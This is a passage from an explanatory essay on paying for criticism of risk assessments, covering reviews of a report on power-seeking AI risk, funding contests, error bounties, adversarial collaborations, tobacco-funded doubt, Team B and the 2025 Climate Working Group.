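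Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but the overall estimate was 65%. Kokotajlo and Nate Soares both worried about the "multi-stage fallacy", the idea that splitting a danger into many steps leads people to underestimate it. People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid giving any step a probability close to 100%. Among the other reviewers, Ben Garfinkel doubted the comparison between training AI and human evolution, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand power to AI voluntarily.

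### What the superforecasters added

Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to recruit 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They wrote their reviews separately in September 2022. Their median overall estimate was 0.3%, though a few gave figures above 10%. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the final median in May 2023 was 1%.

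Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than those in the report, and the last three much lower ones. Multiplying their medians for each step gives only about 0.2%. This is lower than the median of their overall answers, but the two figures needn't be equal.

Carlsmith became only somewhat more skeptical. The written arguments hadn't been very persuasive, superforecasters have less of a record on long-term questions, and Carlsmith already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower estimates. This last reason is sound up to a point, because an expected disagreement still justifies a small change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carlsmith started at 10%, thought it 75% likely that the superforecasters would give a lower estimate, and would have moved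 to 16% if they had given a higher one. A lower estimate should then move Carlsmith to 8%, because 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10.

Carlsmith hadn't written down a prediction beforehand, so nobody can check how much of the disagreement was expected. A year after writing the report, Carlsmith raised the estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. The reviews seem to have been better at showing where people disagreed than at resolving their disagreements.

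### Four contests

With a prize, critics volunteer, and the sponsor decides afterwards whose work to reward. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this on an unusual scale in September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's views on AI.

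The fund published its estimates and offered prizes for analyses that changed them. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund offered similar prizes for changing its estimate of when AGI would arrive.

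Beckstead and colleagues wanted to use prizes to test the claim that experts could easily explain the errors in AI risk arguments but didn't bother to. They also knew that entrants might not trust judges who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject. A panel of superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment would therefore review some entries separately and could recommend prizes for work the fund had wrongly passed over.

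The most ambitious attempt to pay for opposing arguments about AI never produced a result, because FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy took up the idea in 2023 and awarded a total of $225,000 to six winners. It kept the judges, who were its employees, anonymous so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. Changing the judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the score, and clarifying concepts counted for 33%. The judges' own estimates of the probability of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%.

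GiveWell recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. In 2022, its Change Our Mind Contest invited critiques of its cost-effectiveness calculations. The same year, effective altruists ran a broader contest for criticism of their movement, and most of the judges were close to the movement.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Effect on the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | Never judged | Up to $1.5 million each | None, because FTX collapsed |
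| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | 341 | $120,000 | No single decision to change |
| GiveWell, 2022 | 49 | About $100,000 | One estimate expected to change by 5–10% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 | Judges' views didn't move much |

Open Philanthropy's prize money came to about $1,700 per entry, but 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. A skeptic with no strong interest in the subject would have little reason to spend months on an entry that would probably win nothing. Even a 1% chance of winning the Future Fund's largest prize was worth only $15,000 on average. GiveWell reduced this problem by paying $500 for every entry that met its criteria but won no larger prize.

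### Did judges reward agreeable criticism?

The strongest complaints were about the effective altruism contest. Before the judging, Mowshowitz (2022) argued in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that the contest's criteria welcomed criticism of the movement's tactics but discouraged attacks on its basic assumptions, such as utilitarianism. The organizers wanted entries to be constructive and recommend realistic actions where possible. Mowshowitz pointed out that telling people not to raise a problem unless they have a solution is a common way of suppressing criticism.

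The judges gave Mowshowitz an honorable mention and $1,000, though many of them disagreed with his argument. The top prizes went to a detailed critique of GiveWell's models, a review of a well-known forecast of AI progress, and a new framework for population ethics. One reader later judged that an outsider would call only four of the 31 winners criticism of effective altruism itself. That count depends on a narrow definition of criticism, but it broadly supports Mowshowitz's prediction.

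One essay that won no prize looks better in hindsight because it warned that the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, created conflicts of interest. FTX collapsed a few weeks after the judges announced the winners. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay complained that the top prizes had gone to incremental suggestions while the judges ignored "the actual problem". But one judge had listed the conflicts-of-interest essay among the entries worth highlighting that missed a prize. The essay didn't predict the fraud, so a prize probably wouldn't have prevented the collapse.

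Another judge, who had read 170 entries, offered a different explanation in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. People rarely accept a fundamental challenge when they first read it. They start to notice certain problems a little more often, and after about three years they may have changed their minds without remembering why. If so, a contest judged within weeks will reward smaller criticisms. Sponsors could hold back part of the prize money and award it three years later.

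Open Philanthropy's contest drew the opposite complaints. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) acknowledged that the winning essays were more skeptical about AI risk than the judges were. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. Several readers replied that investors hadn't thought about the possibility, so the rates were weak evidence.

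Readers also asked which arguments had changed the judges' minds. Schukraft replied that the entries hadn't collectively moved their views "a ton", and that the judges had liked some essays for stating a position clearly. Two thirds of the score was supposed to reflect changes in belief, so this was disappointing. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which hadn't been part of the contest, calling it the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

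### Why GiveWell could use its criticism

GiveWell got more practical results. One of its researchers found 100 separate suggestions in the 49 entries and recorded how GiveWell planned to deal with each. A first-prize entry about water chlorination was expected to change the estimated value of one program by 5–10%. Another first-prize entry argued that GiveWell could easily overfund programs with uncertain evidence, because a chance overestimate can put a program at the top of a ranking.

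GiveWell didn't expect to add or remove any recommended charities. But its calculations were public, so a critic could show how much the result depended on a particular assumption. Some entrants still proposed changes that GiveWell had already made, because they couldn't follow its spreadsheets.

The most valuable criticism came before the contest began. In July 2022, the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell should model the benefits of treating children for worms as fading over time instead of staying constant. GiveWell expected this change to lower its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10–30%, and thought it would have affected $2–8 million in grants. It later gave the institute $20,000. A sponsor can reward unsolicited criticism too, which encourages people who wouldn't enter a contest.

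### Paying for errors

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find faults in their programs. In February 2024, the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues started ERROR, a similar project for published research, with money from the University of Bern. They choose highly cited papers, mainly in psychology, and pay specialists to look for mistakes in the data, code, statistics and references.

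Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that is larger for more serious errors, according to an article by Elson quoted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*. Horizons (2024), a Swiss research magazine, puts the bonus at 250 to 2,000 francs. Authors get 250 francs for taking part. Reviewers receive the base payment even if they find nothing, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep looking.

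The project began with 250,000 francs and planned to check 100 papers over four years, or 2,500 francs per paper. After the maximum base payment and the author's fee, 1,250 francs per paper remain for bonuses and administration. Spending 2,500 francs on a check is cheap if a false result would otherwise mislead other researchers for years.

Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the first review appeared in May 2024. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel and found only minor errors. One review can't show how common serious errors are. Papers are also reviewed only if their authors agree, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains. Careful authors probably agree more readily than careless ones, so the error rate could be lower among the checked papers than among papers in general.

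Bounties work for errors like a wrong formula, which both sides can usually agree is wrong. They work less well when a risk report's calculations are correct but it leaves out an important reason for reassurance. Reviewers who checked only Carlsmith's multiplication, for example, would have found nothing to correct.

### Redoing the analysis

In 1993, researchers at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that people in the most polluted city died at a 26% higher rate than people in the cleanest one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on this result when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

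Harvard turned to the Health Effects Institute, which gets about half of its core funding from the EPA and half from vehicle makers. The institute picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and had a separate panel review the team's work. The team got the confidential data, compared samples of it with the original records, and repeated the calculations. In 2000, it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as Harvard's figure.

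Krewski's team also tried many other ways of analyzing the data, as well as data from a larger American Cancer Society study. The link between pollution and deaths generally held, though it was stronger among people with less education, and sulfur dioxide seemed to matter too. The original researchers hadn't fully explored these patterns. The EPA kept its limits, but some opponents kept demanding the raw data, and a congressional committee subpoenaed it in 2013.

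The strength of a confirmation as evidence depends on who does the reanalysis. Suppose a reader thinks a result is 70% likely to be right, and that an honest reanalysis would confirm a correct result 95% of the time. If an independent team would confirm a wrong result 30% of the time, its confirmation raises the reader's estimate to 88%. If the original researchers picked a friend who would confirm a wrong result 80% of the time, the friend's confirmation raises the estimate only to about 73%.

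The physicist Richard Muller was a skeptic who thought that earlier groups might have exaggerated global warming by using poor weather stations or stations near growing cities. He started Berkeley Earth in 2010 to check their work, with money from several donors, including a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who opposed climate regulation. Muller's team combined records from about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used.

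In 2011, the team reported that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, much as earlier groups had found. Muller accepted this, and a year later he called himself a converted skeptic and attributed nearly all the warming to people. His evidence for the cause was much weaker than the evidence for the warming itself, because it came mainly from how well a simple curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperatures.

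The blogger Anthony Watts, who had documented badly placed weather stations, promised in advance to accept the project's result but objected to its methods when the result came out. A promise to accept a result is much easier to keep if the person making it has also agreed to the analysis. Muller's change of mind is good evidence partly because he had doubted the record and chosen the methods himself.

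### Designing a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents must agree on an experiment and predict its outcome before they see any data. A neutral arbiter handles disputes, and both sides commit to publishing the results, whatever they are. If they still disagree about what the results mean, each side can write its own interpretation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method after becoming frustrated with the usual exchange of critiques and replies.

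G-TwYST let critics of GM corn comment on its plans, but its scientists kept control of the design. The Transparent Psi Project went further, repeating a 2011 experiment in which the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported that people could sense the future. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and the computer chose the picture's position only afterwards. Bem's participants were right 53.1% of the time.

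Believers and doubters designed the new version together. The software sent each guess straight to a public archive so that nobody could alter it, and outside auditors monitored the study. In about 38,000 guesses, participants were right 49.89% of the time. With that many guesses, chance alone usually gives a result within about half a percentage point of 50%, so an effect as large as Bem's would have been obvious. Believers could still think that people sense the future in other ways, but they would find it hard to blame this result on a design biased against them.

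The same method is harder to use when people disagree about what to measure. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, the two groups are about equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. The team included researchers who had published work supporting each view.

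They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and threw out any that one side considered flawed or biased. That left one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both liberals and conservatives. They had the data analyzed by someone who hadn't published in support of any of the three views or helped to design the studies.

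Across two studies with 6,181 people, conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals, by about 0.05 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid on several measures. Bowes and colleagues concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity are probably unjustified.

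That is useful, but the agreement had drawbacks. The result applies to only one of the 44 measures, and the researchers didn't agree in advance on how large an effect would have to be to matter. One side can therefore say that a 0.05 difference is the predicted effect, while another can say that it is practically zero.

AI may make such projects easier to start. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to list the opposing claims in a dispute and suggest experiments, which the researchers then refined. The dispute was about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. People overestimated it, and did so more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

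Mellers and colleagues didn't run the same process without AI, so we can't tell how much the models helped. They suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. The model's impartiality would be harder to accept in a dispute about AI risk, because one side might distrust the model or the company that built it.

The most successful adversarial collaborations were about disagreements that an experiment could settle within a few years. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the questions whose answers would most change each group's mind were largely different, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. When the two sides differ in this way, a funder may need to pay for two tests, one that could change each side's view.

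### A worked commission

Suppose a foundation has a report estimating an 8% chance that an engineered soil microbe will cause $1 billion of crop damage over the next 30 years. A $40 million program would prevent the damage, so it is worth funding if the chance is above 4%. Before paying for the program, the foundation considers spending $600,000 on a year of criticism of the report.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the critics would lower the estimate to 2%, and a 75% chance that it would end up at 10%. At 2%, the foundation would cancel the program, saving $40 million and accepting an expected loss of $20 million. The criticism is therefore worth:

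0.25 × ($40 million − $20 million) = $5 million

It would still be worth buying if the chance of such a large correction were only 3%.

| What the foundation pays for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two skeptics, working full time for most of the year | $240,000 |
| An outside analyst to rerun the report's model | $90,000 |
| A joint experiment on the most important crux | $150,000 |
| The report's authors' time for answering questions | $40,000 |
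| An arbiter and administration | $40,000 |
| Error bounties and a prize for objections from anyone else | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$600,000** |

The foundation should ask a body with no stake in the program, such as a scientific society, to choose the skeptics. One should be a soil microbiologist who had already said publicly that the danger was much smaller than 8%. That body could pick the other by lot from microbiologists who had never written about the danger. This would give a rough idea of what specialists think when they didn't come to the subject out of concern. The body should publish how many people it invited, how many refused and how many quit, with their reasons.

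The skeptics should get the same fee whatever they conclude, unlike the paid advocates in the models, who are rewarded for winning. The analyst also gets a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each confirmed error. The arbiter decides which errors count, so the report's authors can't save the foundation money by denying errors.

**Data access.** Before the work starts, the authors hand over the model, its code, the raw field measurements and a list of the results they left out. If farmers supplied confidential records, the analyst can use those records on a secure computer, as Krewski's team did with the health data. The authors also explain each input in a sentence or two, so the critics don't have to guess what a spreadsheet does.

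In the first month, the report's authors write down what evidence would lower their estimate to 4% and predict what the skeptics will conclude. Each skeptic gives an estimate before talking to the other skeptics or the authors. For the next six months, the skeptics look for objections while the analyst reruns the model. The two sides then agree on a crux to test, such as how long the microbe survives in unsterilized soil, and on what result would count as reassuring. The experiment takes three months, which leaves about two for writing and replies.

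The skeptics and the analyst can publish everything they find, including a conclusion that the report was right. The foundation gets 30 days to point out factual errors or confidential information but can't block publication. The contracts should set these terms at the start, since four of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report declined to make their reviews public.

The foundation keeps a public list of every objection, much as GiveWell tracked its 100 suggestions. Within 60 days, the authors must mark each objection as accepted, rejected or unresolved, explain why, and say how much it changed their estimate. The foundation then announces whether it will buy the $40 million program, and the skeptics can add a final response to the published report.

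## When commissioned doubt misleads

The foundation in the soil microbe example would pay for criticism because it wants to know whether its report is right. A sponsor can also pay for research to make a real danger look uncertain, as American tobacco companies did for more than four decades.

In 1953, researchers showed that cigarette tar painted on mice caused tumors. That December, the heads of six tobacco companies met and agreed to counter such findings with research of their own, as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *TIRC Announced*, a document from the industry's files, describes the full-page advertisement that introduced the committee in more than 400 newspapers. The companies promised to support impartial research, but a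 chemist at R.J. Reynolds had already reviewed 78 papers for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call what followed the "tobacco strategy". The companies publicized independent studies that suited them, for example in a pamphlet sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. They also paid for new research and published only the results that helped them.

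Many of the scientists who took the money were honest and didn't share the companies' view. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991), in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, surveyed people with grants from the council. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reports that 93% of them strongly believed smoking caused most lung cancer deaths. But only about one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. The companies could therefore pay respected scientists to study other things while telling the public that research on smoking was continuing.

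According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the council's head, James Glenn, admitted to Congress that it had also bypassed its board of outside scientists to fund "special projects" that industry lawyers wanted for future lawsuits. A legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998.

It is hard to say how much all this delayed action on smoking, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies also gave politicians money. Two models examine parts of the strategy separately.

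### Funding people who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with a medical disaster. In the 1970s, many cardiologists thought drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

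Drug companies funded the second group. When Winkle began to find deadly side effects, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth, who kept the views he had held before taking industry money, went on to write textbooks and advise regulators. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

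Holman and Bruner's model has 20 scientists comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment succeeds 50% of the time, but each scientist's methods make the two options look somewhat better or worse than they are. Each scientist runs 50 to 100 trials per round, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues. Now and then someone leaves, and a newcomer learns the methods of one of the remaining scientists:

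chance of learning a scientist's methods = that scientist's trials ÷ all the remaining scientists' trials

The sponsor pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look good enough, for example by showing a success rate above 48%. It never asks anyone to change a method or hide a result.

To see how the field drifts in a simplified case, suppose a quarter of the scientists use methods that favor the drug, each runs 75 trials, and a whole generation retires at once.

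| Generation | No sponsor | Sponsor adds 20 trials each | Sponsor adds 100 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| First | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Second | 25% | 35% | 64% |
| Third | 25% | 40% | 81% |
| Fourth | 25% | 46% | 91% |

In the full simulations, even modest funding made the scientists significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect depends on scientists using different methods, because otherwise the sponsor has no reason to select one scientist over another.

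Independent funding can make matters worse. Suppose a public agency funds any scientist who runs at least 75 trials. A scientist who could run only 60 alone wouldn't qualify, but 20 industry-funded trials would bring the total to 80, so the agency would pay too. The scientists did better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real sponsor knows in advance which results each scientist will get, and that no agency can reliably tell who has industry money. In their version, the sponsor has to learn from past results, but it still pulls the field toward the wrong answer. Giving some grants at random seemed to counteract this. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that regulators' drug-approval rules also limit which methods companies can choose. If regulators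 had insisted on counting deaths, companies would have gained much less by funding people who counted heartbeats.

The model can't show how often this happens, but sponsors tend to get favorable results even from rigorous trials. Oostrom compares trials of the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, but in only one of the three with other funding. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so this example is weak evidence by itself. Oostrom finds the same tendency in a wider set of drug trials.

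Even if nobody exaggerated, a worried foundation could cause the same drift in the other direction. If it mostly funded people who estimate a danger by imagining scenarios, and rarely funded people who start from how often similar things have happened, the first group would train more of the next generation of researchers.

### Sharing only the results that suit

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, a propagandist can mislead policy makers without funding any scientists. Scientists know that option A works 50% of the time, but not whether option B works slightly more or slightly less often. In fact, B works slightly more often. (For tobacco, B stands for the view that smoking is harmful.) Policy makers start out leaning toward A. They do no research, but they hear from some of the scientists and update correctly on every result they see. The propagandist shows them every real result that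 favors A and no others.

Suppose B's success rate can only be 55% or 45%, it is in fact 55%, and each of 20 scientists tests B ten times per round. The average study then has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a margin of +1. But 26% of studies will have fewer than five successes by chance, and their average margin is about −3. Each point of positive margin multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, and each point of negative margin divides them by the same number.

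Consider a policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists:

margin from scientists = 10 × 1 = +10

margin from the propagandist = 20 × 0.26 × −3 ≈ −16

The propagandist misleads the policy maker, even though every result is real and the scientists are steadily learning the truth. The table shows the typical effect after three rounds on a policy maker who initially gave B a 25% chance of being better.

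| Scientists consulted | Belief in B without a propagandist | Belief in B with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 99% | 1% |
| 15 of 20 | Over 99% | 17% |
| 20 of 20 | Over 99% | 80% |

Part of the propagandist's influence comes from policy makers counting a study twice when they receive it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the model without double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who consulted many scientists. Someone who has seen every study and counts each one once can't be misled this way.

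Larger studies help a great deal. With 100 tests per study instead of ten, about 13% of studies point the wrong way, and with 1,000 tests fewer than 0.1% do. The propagandist also has fewer misleading results to share if B is much better than A. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because a policy maker who still listens to only ten of them will hear more misleading results from the propagandist.

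A propagandist who does their own research gains most by splitting it into the smallest studies possible. If they run 1,000 tests as separate studies, about 450 will fail, and they can publish just those. Journalists can cause a milder version of the problem without meaning to. In the model, always reporting one result for each side never made policy makers' beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random, and it often slowed their learning.

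The policy makers in the model never wonder why someone is sending them these studies, so the model probably exaggerates how easily a careful reader would be fooled. It also can't prove that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation. But it shows that checking whether each cited study is sound isn't enough. A hired skeptic who lists only the weak points of a risk report is also sharing selectively. That does little harm when the decision maker has read the whole report, but it can badly mislead one who sees only the list.

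### Team B

Members of President Ford's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces and proposed that outsiders analyze the same secret data. CIA director William Colby resisted in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, when Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

There were three B Teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the last of these, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. His team argued that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that CIA analysts had missed this by assuming Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

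In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the procedure but not which side was right. It called outside review legitimate and said that both technical teams made a constructive contribution. But it found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the team on objectives, because they all came from one part of the range of opinion. Members of the board that wanted gloomier estimates had helped choose the team. The CIA weakened its own side by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious outsiders, and someone leaked a one-sided account to the press.

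Many of Team B's specific claims turned out to be wrong. It projected that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. The CIA had argued that the plane was for use near Soviet borders rather than against the United States, and CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that the Soviets did deploy it that way. Team B also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for tracking submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have secretly deployed one. Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s, according to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*.

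Team B was still right that analysts put too little effort into understanding the motives behind Soviet policy, although its own guess about those motives was poor. In 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviets to level off at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but they built 709. The analysts had paid too little attention to how threatening nearby American forces looked from Moscow. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an official review of the team's work, calls the charge of consistent underestimation far too simplistic but accepts that analysts neglected Soviet motives.

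### The 2025 Climate Working Group

In 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers known for criticizing mainstream climate assessments: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

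The group's report, published that July, argued that greenhouse gases were probably affecting the American climate less severely than many scientists believe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it when proposing to repeal the 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal climate rules depend on that finding.

Within about five weeks, more than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages. They accused the group of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting the research it cited. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, for example, complained that the group had used a figure from a paper to suggest that models performed badly, when the paper had found that they generally performed well. In September, the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that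 the evidence for it had grown stronger since. But the group also objected to studies that rely on an implausibly high forecast of emissions, a criticism that Hausfather and other mainstream scientists had made for years.

Two environmental groups sued in August 2025 under a law that requires government advisory committees to include balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings. The Energy Department replied that the group's five members had only exchanged facts with an official, and soon disbanded the group. Judge William Young rejected that defense in September and ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law. TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* reports that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

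The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested, and it didn't address the science. Energy Central's *DOE's climate warming FACA fiasco* explains that the violations became "established as a matter of law" because the department hadn't denied them. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judge found no persuasive evidence that the EPA had broken the law, and accepted that releasing the group's records had remedied the harm from withholding them.

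The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026 anyway. The group's report had helped to launch the policy, but the agency based its final decision on a legal argument about its powers under the Clean Air Act instead of the group's scientific case. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

### Telling useful opposition from misleading opposition

Choosing critics for their views can make sense, since a convinced skeptic will often look harder for flaws than a neutral contractor. The danger is greater when everyone on a panel holds the same view and the panel's report replaces a broader assessment. The Climate Working Group would have been less of a problem if the 400 dismissed scientists had still been at work and had to respond to its report. Skill also matters, so a sponsor who wants one skeptic should choose the one whose work other specialists find hardest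 to dismiss.

Commissioned opposition is less trustworthy when its sponsor already wants a particular answer, but it can still be useful. The same board pushed for all three B Teams, and two of them did useful work. Those two had technical questions, which gave both sides something definite to check, whereas people could argue about Soviet intentions endlessly. The Health Effects Institute, partly funded by vehicle makers, confirmed a pollution result that many in industry disliked. In research on genetically modified crops, company ties were associated with favorable results, but publicly funded trials also found the crops safe.

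Outsiders can correct a biased panel if its work is public. The Climate Working Group's critics could answer quickly because its report was public. Team B's report stayed secret until the 1990s, so outsiders couldn't examine it while it could still affect policy. Criticism is also more useful if the panel has to answer it. The Energy Department disbanded the Climate Working Group just after public comments closed, before the group had revised its draft.

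Researchers are free to report an unwelcome result only if they can still get another contract afterwards. Winkle published his worries about heart drugs without interference, but the companies then stopped paying him. Even complete freedom does little if the sponsor has picked people who are very unlikely to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The five climate critics said they had accepted the work on condition that no official would edit it, and that the department had kept its promise.

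### Could an establishment use these tests to exclude its critics?

Commissioned doubt can mislead because established researchers often decide who counts as skilled and which panels are balanced. By the mid-1980s, judging heart drugs by their effect on the heartbeat had become standard practice. A panel that reflected cardiologists' opinions at the time might have included few people who shared Lown's caution, and most of its reviewers would have used the same misleading method.

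It is better to use the tests to decide how much weight a panel's conclusion deserves than to reject every panel that fails one. A panel that fails can still make good criticisms, such as Team B's complaint about how little analysts knew of Soviet motives, so people should still check its individual arguments.

Some requirements are also harder to abuse than others. Critics need no one's permission to publish their data, list the evidence they left out, name their funders and say what would change their minds. Titotal criticized the AI 2027 model that way. If critics must win a journal's approval or an official nomination, their opponents may be able to block them.

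Established bodies should have to meet the same standards. The National Academies' committee on modified crops would have lost some marks for disclosure, and the Falmouth workshop would have lost some for its public summary. A sponsor could also award some grants by lottery among competent applicants, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest. Some of the money would go to weak projects, but nobody would have to judge whether an applicant's view is respectable.

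Commissioning doubt doesn't require giving each side half the seats. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, reporting one result from each side makes the evidence look more evenly divided than it is. One or two strong critics with a guaranteed right to publish a dissent may be enough. For about 30 years, Air Force intelligence used footnotes in most of the relevant national estimates to argue that the Soviets were seeking decisive superiority. Officials could read both views together, and historians could later compare them with what the Soviets did.
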